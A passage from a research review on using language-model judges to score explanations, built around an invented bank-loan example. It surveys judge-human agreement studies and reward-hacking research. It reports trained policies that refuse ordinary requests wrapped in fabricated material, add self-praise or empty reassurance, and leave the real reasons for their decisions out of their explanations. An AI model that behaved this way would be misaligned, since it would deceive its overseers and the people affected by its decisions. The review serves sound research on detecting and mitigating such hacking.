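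Kappa between the models and the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest value, on sufficiency, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Only two of the 18 confidence intervals were entirely above zero. When Llama was shown examples of the expert's assessments, its kappa fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on sufficiency and from 0.29 to 0.12 on support.

This should have been a fairly easy test. The first expert chose whole paragraphs, but the computer methods often returned fragments such as "stated that, based", and the second expert rejected most of them. A model that could only tell paragraphs from fragments would probably have agreed with the second expert quite often. The models dated from 2024, however, and stronger ones might do better. Only one expert rated the passages, so the study doesn't measure how often another lawyer would have agreed with those ratings.

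### The studies side by side

The table gives the main results. The last column shows how well people agreed with one another, where a figure is available.

| Study | Explanations | People | Judge | Agreement between judge and people | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 300, on logic, fact-checks and hate speech; rated 1–7 | 7 trained students | GPT-3.5 | Pearson 0.64 to 0.89 | Alpha 0.72 |
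| Khan and colleagues | 110 of circuit parts (three levels), 62 of whole tasks (right or wrong) | 2 students | GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro | Kappa 0.75 and 0.86 | Kappa 0.80 and 0.96 |
| *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* | 500, by models of their own answers; three labels | 3 | One model | Same label for 93.6% | Kappa 0.87 |
| *RouterInterp* | Of a model's internal routing; two labels | 2 | One model | Kappa 0.60 | Kappa 0.49 |
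| Belouadah and colleagues | 198, of moves in a game; rated 0–2 | Experts | Vote of three models | Weighted kappa 0.63 and 0.61 | – |
| *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* | 24, of software failures | 12 | Several models | High on cause and action, lower on brevity | Never unanimous on brevity |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Of 6 flower identifications; rated 1–5 | 38 | GPT-4o and Mistral | Averages differed in 9 of 15 tests (GPT-4o) and 5 of 15 (Mistral) | – |
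| *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* | 100, of film recommendations; rated 1–5 | 216 | 14 models | Alpha 0.45, tau 0.41 (best judge) | Alpha 0.04 to 0.11 |
| *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* | By compressed models of their own answers | User study | Three models | Pearson about 0.5 at most, not significant | – |
| *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* | Justifications of management advice; rated 1–5 | 16 experts | One model | Spearman 0.92 | Correlation 0.16 |
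| Namazov and colleagues | 30 sets of passages from legal cases | 1 expert | Three open-weight models | Kappa −0.23 to 0.40 | – |

### What accounts for the spread

The studies differ in too many ways to compare using the table alone, so the best evidence comes from comparisons within a study. In Khan and colleagues' study, the same people and model judges agreed much more when they had a reference answer. But the two students also agreed much more with each other when they had one, so a reference answer seems to make the question easier for everybody, not especially for the model.

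The bank could also provide a reference, because its developers know the 40% limit and the applicant's figures. A judge with this information would probably reject the false explanation about credit history. It would accept the dense one about DSTI, which is true. The reference would help the judge rate faithfulness, but not whether an applicant could follow the explanation.

Coarse scales also raise agreement, as GPT-3.5's scores on two-level and seven-level scales show. This is more useful for evaluation than for training, because coarse scales produce more ties, and GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of explanations with equal marks. In Lunar Lander, three quarters of the experts' marks for soundness were the top mark. If the bank's explanations were marked in the same proportions, all the marks in a random group of four would be equal nearly a third of the time.

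How closely a model judge matches human ratings can depend more on who the human raters are than on which model is the judge. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowd workers. A judge 64 times larger did not close this gap. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low correlations. They appear to have applied a different standard, since the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's did.

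The bank faces the same choice, although its judge rates explanations rather than summaries. It could easily ask a few loan officers to check the judge, but a high correlation with their ratings might be almost no evidence that the judge matches applicants' ratings. Narayanan's result also gives some reason to doubt the common practice of discarding raters who disagree. Huang and colleagues may have been right that their crowd workers were unreliable, but low agreement between individuals does not rule out a consistent average across many of them.

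Averaging the experts' ratings partly explains the management result. Ratings from pairs of experts had a correlation of only about 0.16 on average, but individual differences largely cancel out in the mean of 16 ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, such a mean would have a reliability of roughly 0.75, which makes it a fairly stable target for a judge. The same judge would have matched the mean of only two or three ratings much less closely.

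Length and style can make human and model ratings agree for reasons that have little to do with understanding. In the recommender study, if the only link between the two sets of ratings were that both tended to be higher for longer explanations, they would still have a correlation of about 0.23 (the product of their correlations with word count, 0.46 and 0.51). Both also tended to be higher for explanations that were harder to read, and this tendency was stronger in the models' ratings, which had a correlation of −0.53 with reading ease, compared with −0.31 for people's. Training on the models' ratings could therefore make explanations harder to read than training on people's ratings would.

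In the same study, when the prompt told the writer to aim for transparency, both the models and people gave higher ratings for transparency. The models also gave higher ratings for how well the explanation helped the reader understand the recommendation, which is close to what the bank wants to measure, but people's ratings for that did not rise significantly.

Agreement also looks better when a study includes some very bad explanations. In the ranking of film prompts, people and models put seven of the ten pairs in the same order, but four of those seven involve the prompt that both ranked last. They agree on only three of the other six pairs, which is what guessing would give, although the averages are so close that the order may be partly chance. When Belouadah and colleagues added explanations with deliberate errors to their test, the share of unsound explanations that the judges caught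 rose from 66% to 80%. In the legal study, however, agreement was poor even though the passages varied widely in quality.

A more capable judge helps in some cases. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's in the recommender study, which recommends using models with at least 120 billion parameters. But GPT-3.5 had higher correlations with trained students than far stronger models had with ordinary film viewers, so capability can't be the main reason the correlations vary. The most recent judges named in the table, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, had reference answers. There has been little testing of how well today's strongest models match lay readers on clarity without a reference.

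### Explanations of the same case

None of the agreement figures in the table measures whether a judge ranks several explanations of the same case as people would, which is the agreement the bank needs for a reward. Huang and colleagues had only one explanation per case, so their pairs always mixed different cases. In the film study, all five prompts explained some of the same recommendations, but each participant saw explanations from only one prompt, so nobody compared two explanations of the same recommendation. Khan and colleagues and Namazov and colleagues did have people rate several explanations of each case, but they calculated kappa over all the explanations together.

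*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation for the actions of game-playing agents. One was based on simple rules that approximated the agent's behaviour, one on examples of its past actions, and one on neither. GPT-4o ranked the three explanations of each action and usually put the rule-based one first. In a separate study, people also preferred the rule-based explanations and predicted the agent's next action more accurately with them. GPT-4o and people therefore favoured the same method overall, but they might have disagreed about which explanation was best for many of the individual actions.

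There is also some indirect evidence that a strong judge can usefully rank versions of the same explanation. Belouadah and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its explanation of a move several times while a judge scored each version, and the program returned the highest-scoring version. In Lunar Lander, Llama-3.1-70B wrote every version and every criticism. The final explanations averaged 1.22 out of 2 for soundness when Llama also scored the versions, and 1.90 when DeepSeek R1 scored them.

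R1's scores must have favoured better versions fairly often for that to happen. But the test covered only 15 situations in a game with known rules, and the judge had a description of those rules. The search also lasted only four rounds, so the writer had little opportunity to find text that R1 overrated.

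## How a trained model comes to exploit its judge

A reinforcement learning run can last hundreds of steps, which gives a policy far more chances to find text that its judge overrates than four rounds of rewriting would. It might find, for example, empty reassurance like that at the end of the bank's explanations.

### When a rising score counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

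J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average reward. Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the quality. In their example, a robot's owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse.

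They proved that when policies can choose at random in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. A language model picks its words at random, so almost any judge is hackable by this definition. The bank can therefore assume that its judge could fail, but the definition doesn't show whether a particular training run has gone wrong.

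Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to the policy as it was before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's outputs. Hacking has occurred if the trained policy then has a lower true reward than the starting one:

J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

One of their cases is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as a proxy for short journey times. With ordinary drivers, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journey times. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

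Hacking in this sense requires a correlation, which excludes judges that never agreed with people. Such hacking is therefore a failure of the third premise, not the second.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser definition based on the trend. They count a run as hacked when the judge's bias contributes more and more to the score while true quality stays flat or falls. Suppose applicants can predict 5 out of 10 of the bank's decisions before training, 8 at step 300 and 7 at step 600, while the judge's ratings rise throughout. Hacking began around step 300 by the looser definition, but it has not happened by the stricter one because the explanations are still better than at the start. The bank would want to know about the decline under either definition, since the model was better at step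 300.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the judge's error that depends on features of the text, such as its length or tone, so it recurs when the judge rates text with the same features. The rest is random noise.

A bias that is the same for every explanation does no harm in training, just as a harsh judge does none. Noise wastes some of the training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton worked out how much in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an output with score s is

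mean quality + (s − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise have equal variances, an explanation that scores two points above the mean is expected to be one point better than the mean. The scores exaggerate the improvement, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. So if quality falls while scores rise, either the noise has a more extreme distribution than this or the judge has a bias that training has led the policy to exploit.

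Suppose the bank's judge adds 0.5 to the score of any explanation that contains self-praise, such as a closing claim that it is clear and complete. The policy writes four explanations of one refusal, and the third contains self-praise.

| Explanation | True quality | Judge's score | Advantage if the judge scored quality alone | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.34 | 0.12 |
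| Second | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Third, with self-praise | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.45 | 1.50 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.34 | −1.27 |

The explanation of quality 0.5 scores 0.3 points higher than the one of quality 0.7, so training reinforces the worse explanation far more strongly. The bonus favours the same feature in every group, so its effect accumulates, unlike that of a random error.

Once all four explanations praise themselves, each gets the same bonus, so the advantages depend on quality again. Training might then improve the explanations again, but it would not remove the praise, because an explanation without it would lose the 0.5-point bonus. A bias towards length is worse in this respect, because the policy can always write a longer explanation.

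### Testing against a reference judge

To observe hacking, researchers need a measure of true quality that costs less than human ratings. They usually use a reference judge, a method that goes back to Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained policies on the small models' scores and used the large model to check the results.

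The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula described the large model's score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β). If α were three times β, the score would peak at a distance of about 7.4 and lose its whole gain by about 20. Larger reward models led to better results. A larger policy gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

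Later studies have used the same design. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a new formula using a reference model of 70 billion parameters and small models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They again found that performance can level off or decline beyond a certain distance. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model this way without constraining it to stay near its starting point. Its reference score fell from 16.4 to 9.2, which meets even their strict definition of hacking.

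### High agreement did not prevent it

The judges in these early experiments were networks that output a number. Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, repeated the design with judges of the kind the bank would use. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller judges trained to imitate it were Qwen3 models. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on fixed examples (Krippendorff's alpha) and what happened to the policies trained on its ratings.

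| Judge | Agreement | Result of training on its ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, rates without reasoning | 0.88 | Severe hacking |
| 14B, rates without reasoning but with the reference judge's rubrics | 0.90 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 0.86 | Severe hacking |
| 4B, learned from the reference judge's written reasoning | 0.86 | High reference scores, through deceptive outputs |
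| 8B, learned from the reference judge's written reasoning | 0.89 | High reference scores, through deceptive outputs |

Agreement did not predict the outcome of training. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training with one of the two judges that had the lowest produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. Using a larger non-reasoning judge raised the peak in the reference judge's scores and delayed the fall that followed, but did not prevent it.

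The policies trained on the last two judges learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusals with fabricated material that led the judge to approve them. Their reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so they looked successful until the researchers read the outputs. All 100 outputs they inspected from one policy followed this strategy. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions to warn about the strategy, but the judge still did not detect it.

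The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, one policy with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of several much larger models. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's section of difficult requests, but a policy trained on comparisons instead of ratings scored 86.2% there, also by deceiving the judge.

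Treating the reference judge's score as true quality can hide reward hacking. The deceptive policies' scores rose with both judges, so by that measure they had not hacked anything, and only reading the outputs showed that they had. A bank that checked its judge against a second language model could therefore see both scores rise while its model stopped explaining its decisions.

Giving the judge the right answer does not rule out hacking either, although it raised agreement with people in the studies of circuits. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer to each mathematics problem and rated solutions from 1 to 5. Its ratings rose sharply, but the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the policy began to fill its solutions with brackets and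 web-page tags. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run that collapsed because a much larger judge, with 72 billion parameters, rewarded answers that were little more than an opening phrase.

### Judge errors and rubric gaps

When a judge applies a rubric, the policy can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, measured the two separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same outputs but was not used in training.

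To find the judge's mistakes, the researchers compared the policy's answers to 300 test questions every 25 steps. They looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated an *exploitation rate*:

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the bank's judge newly credits one explanation for naming a specific reason (weight 3), a second for stating both the applicant's figure and the limit (weight 2), and a third for suggesting a change (weight 1). The second explanation gives only the limit, and the whole panel rejects its credit, so the exploitation rate is 2/6, or 33%. The measure is conservative because it counts a credit as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it.

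| Subject | Reward from GPT-4o-mini | Reward from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones. Its mistakes made up a much larger share of the policy's later gains. Some of that difference is expected, because criteria the policy already met could not be newly credited. That share could also rise simply because the policy was running out of genuine improvements. But HealthBench, an outside test, suggests that the medical policy did get worse. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316. Medical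 policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini as the smaller one.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. Three kinds of failure covered them all:

- In 36.0%, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for some of them. The bank's example of one figure out of two is a case of this.
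- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer contained it. An explanation might say that repayments are high, and the judge might supply the missing limit for itself.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something related but different, such as a remark about the applicant's finances where the criterion asked for the reason for refusal.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that a stronger judge makes the same kinds of errors, but less often.

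Gaps in the rubric were a separate problem from judging errors. The researchers took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, which had relatively few judging errors, and asked the panel to compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

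The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric. The bank's rubric also mostly rewards content, which accounts for 6 of its 8 points. An explanation that listed five reasons for a refusal, only one of them true, could earn full marks.

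Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel, the *self-internalization gap*. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and measure how probable those answers are with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the tokens typically have a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. As the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it, the gap moves towards zero.

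In the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap levelled off or widened partway through training, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising almost to the end. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The bank could calculate it easily because it has access to its own model's probabilities. But the gap would not have revealed the problem with the rubrics, because with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge it kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though the panel without the rubric still preferred the untrained model.

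The researchers ran each configuration only once, so chance could account for some of the differences between runs. The panel also consists of language models. It matched human experts about as well as human graders match one another in comparable tests, but it was tested on the kind of answers the starting model gives. The Meta and Yale results give reason to worry that the match may not hold for answers from a trained model.

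### Why some biases surface sooner

In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which biases the judge has. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore planted known biases in a judge, in a test environment called CHERRL. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each output against a rubric. Another checks for a single feature and adds 0.5 if the feature is present, as in the self-praise example. Because the two scores are kept separate, the researchers can see when the total rises but the rubric score does not.

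They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct, which contains tasks with detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. On each, they tested four planted biases, which favoured certain words, a tone of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the total had diverged from the rubric score and the favoured feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. The exact step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result.

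| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio before hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The other two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, showed no hacking. The researchers suspect the model rarely produced those features in those settings and needed more time to come across them.

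The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good and bad outputs during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. At a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of the bad outputs contained self-praise, about 6% of the good ones did. Features with low ratios took longest to spread, probably because training on genuine quality discouraged them. A feature that accompanies good work gets reinforced along with it. The pattern is clear within each dataset, but the evidence comes from six runs of one small model.

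How fast a bias spread after its onset depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. Most features became much more common within 100 steps, but the fixed format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Qwen3-4B had trouble producing this format even when the researchers simply asked for it. It succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features.

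The harm to performance also varied. On the HealthBench test, the starting model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with a bias towards tone gave a score of 43.2, towards certain words 44.4, and towards self-praise 36.1. Only the self-praise run counts as hacking by the strict definition, because the other two still scored slightly above the starting model. On a test of following instructions, all three hacked VerInstruct runs ended below the starting model.

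Wang, Hao and colleagues used the same six runs to test a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log, including the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but can't see the planted bonus. It compares early outputs with late ones, guesses which feature has spread, counts it, and narrows down when the increase began. The best version's estimate of the onset was off from the reference by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 to 70 steps for general coding agents given the same logs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation each failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. Similarly, a single explanation with a reassuring last sentence looks normal, and the bank can see the problem only by comparing this month's explanations with last month's.

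Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that judges already had. Their judges checked mathematics answers against a reference and sometimes accepted worthless ones, such as a lone bracket. For each of 14 kinds of worthless answer, they calculated *exposure* by multiplying how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. Hacking occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. The kind with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, while the kind the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6.

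Testing the judge alone is therefore not enough for the bank. Suppose the policy writes 256 explanations per step. If 2% contain an empty reassurance and the judge overrates 60% of those, about three explanations per step are rewarded for it. If 0.3% contain an invented statistic and the judge overrates 90% of those, only about 0.7 per step are rewarded. The reassurance would probably spread first, even though the judge overrates invented statistics more often. The order can change later, as it did in several runs where a kind of answer that the judge accepted more readily overtook the first one.

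Lyu and colleagues also compared two related judges. The more accurate one on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) led to hacking in all three runs on hard problems, while the other did so in only one, because the more accurate judge was far more likely to accept the worthless answers. Hacking never occurred on easy problems, where most honest answers earn the reward and a worthless one therefore gains little by comparison. In a group of eight answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.54 if six are accepted. The bank's first trouble is therefore likely to come with complicated refusals, where the policy's honest explanations score badly.

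The starting model for these policies almost never wrote the worthless answers on its own (19 times in 174,760) and showed no hacking within 300 steps, so the researchers had to teach it the patterns beforehand. That is mildly reassuring about lone brackets, but no one would have to teach a model to write empty reassurances and unnecessary figures, because they are common in ordinary prose.

### Has anyone hacked a judge of explanations?

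No published experiment seems to have used ratings of explainability as the reward, trained a policy until it exploited the judge, and measured how much worse the explanations became. The studies above concern general requests, medical and scientific answers, and mathematics, but two others come closer to such an experiment.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software for reviewing contracts. An agent decided whether a clause broke the rules and gave its reasons, and a judge compared those reasons with a human reviewer's. A second language model kept rewriting the agent's instructions to raise the judge's scores. The second model found that the judge weighted certain terms heavily, and added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at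 finding faulty clauses.

Here the judge rewarded explanations for vocabulary over substance, and the optimiser found this weakness without any hint. The evidence is thin, though. The test sets for these tasks had fewer than 20 cases each, and no set that small can yield both percentages, so the two rates must come from different numbers of cases. The optimiser also changed the agent's instructions, not its weights, so the case doesn't show how quickly reinforcement learning would find the same weakness.

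In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the preferences of reward models that scored an answer and its explanation together. In one task, they told the model not to rely on stereotypes and asked it to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a named occupation. They called an explanation unfaithful if the model chose the stereotyped pronoun, would have chosen the other pronoun if the sentence had said "person" instead of the occupation, and did not admit to using the stereotype.

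Training on one reward model's preferences raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%, or from 14.1% to 25.0% when taking the majority of 16 answers to each question. Training on a second reward model's preferences lowered the share from 13.7% to 13.2%, and from 14.1% to 9.8% with the majority of 16. In another task, where the model was given the solution to a mathematics problem and told not to look at it, both reward models increased unfaithfulness, by between 1 and 7 percentage points.

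The reward models had access to the explanations but not to the process that produced the answers. Suppose the bank's model uses applicants' postcodes, and the judge marks down any explanation that mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by leaving postcodes out of its explanations while still using them in its decisions. Ferreira and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. A run with GRPO and a prompted rating might go differently, but the judge would still have no access to the process behind the answers.

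The rest is inferred from other tasks. Judges that give credit for unstated content may be a particular risk for explanations. The bank's judge reads the application alongside the explanation, so it can fill in a missing limit or figure that an applicant may not be able to. The policy could then leave out information that readers need without lowering its score.

The results on timing suggest that if the judge overrates features the policy already writes often, the policy should learn to exploit them much sooner than it learns self-praise. Specific figures, a friendly tone and a definite reason are such features, and all are common in good explanations. A false but specific reason has all three, and applicants in the invented example rated it highest. It could spread through the bank's explanations while ratings from the judge, a reference judge and the applicants all rose. To catch it, the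 bank would have to change the stated factor and rerun its own model.

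## Ways of making the judge harder to exploit

A stronger judge that reasons before it rates makes fewer mistakes, but policies have learned to deceive such judges too. So developers have also tried changing the reward during training, fixing the rubric beforehand, training the judge to rate for the right reasons, and adding a check that does not depend on ratings. In most of these experiments, language models rather than people assessed the results.

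### Changing the criteria at every step

During a long training run, a policy can find an easy way to meet a criterion and then earn the same points for it at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable. At each step, their method randomly drops some of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from those that remain. The judge still checks the whole rubric in one call, so no extra calls are needed.

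The program must drop the same criteria for all outputs for the same prompt. Suppose the bank's model writes the same explanation twice, and it scores 0.875 on the full rubric because it suggests nothing the applicant could change. If the program drops the criterion about suggestions for the first copy, that copy scores (3 + 2 + 2)/7 = 1. If it drops the criterion about the reason for the second copy, that copy scores (2 + 0 + 2)/5 = 0.8. GRPO would then treat the first copy as better, although the texts are identical.

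Dropout affects explanations differently depending on how they got ahead of their group. Let d_k be an explanation's weighted lead over the group average on criterion k. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the explanation's total lead has

mean = (1 − f) Σ d_k

variance = f(1 − f) Σ d_k²

Suppose two explanations each lead by 3 points, one on a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of three. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 1.5, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and 0.87 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism, and the formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The same noise would also slow genuine improvement on a single important criterion, such as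 naming the real reason.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers against rubrics that averaged 27 to 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the trained models' answers to questions from other datasets. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores (%) for steps 400 to 600.

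| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropout | About 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are more convincing than those in medicine. A second run of the 4B medical model with 50% dropout scored 23.1, down from 26.2 in the first run and no better than the run without dropout. The researchers ran nearly every other configuration only once, so chance could explain medical gains of one to three points. Too much dropout also hurt the 8B medical model, which scored half a point lower with 60% dropout than with none.

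Rubrics often contain the same requirement twice in different words. 50% dropout removes both copies only about a quarter of the time, so the policy is usually still rewarded for the same behaviour. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons, but the largest difference came from one of two pairs of runs, and ordinary dropout did better in the other pair.

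Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On science, Claude's score for the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. A developer who trained without dropout but kept the best version would have a model that scored 67.5, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. The developer would need a trusted reference judge to identify that version.

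The bank would also get little variation from dropout, because its rubric has only four criteria and the program must keep three.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as whether the explanation is true. Under the bank's rubric, the false explanation about credit history would get full marks because it gives a specific reason, two figures and a suggestion, all in plain words, while the true, plain explanation would get 0.875.

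*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rubrics written by language models reward dishonest answers. In each task, the model is under pressure to draw a conclusion that the supplied evidence does not support. Eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer and an honest one. Opus 5 then checked the designed answer against a list of which claims the evidence allowed and which it ruled out. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if the designed answer violated this list and scored at least as high as the honest one.

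One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of Covid-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A model's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, which confuses a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect. The designed answer scored 100, while the honest answer, that the evidence gave no such probability, scored 36.

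Across the 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% (Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the rubrics each model wrote. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. The same attacker could not exploit any of the 45 when the rubrics followed the researchers' own lists of allowed claims. Rubrics that resisted this attacker were therefore possible for these tasks, but whoever wrote them had to know what an honest answer could say. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the share of their rubrics that were exploited on the hard tasks from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%.

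The bank could face a similar problem when several factors together lead to a refusal. A rubric that demands one specific reason with a figure would then reward an explanation in which both are made up.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, turned this kind of attack into a way of repairing rubrics. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacking model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
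2. A second model checks that the response really gets full marks, and a third confirms that the flaw is present and serious.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

In the bank example, the attacker might submit the false explanation about credit history, and the repair would require the explanation to name the factor that caused the refusal. But the models can find this flaw only if they know that the decision depended on debt repayments.

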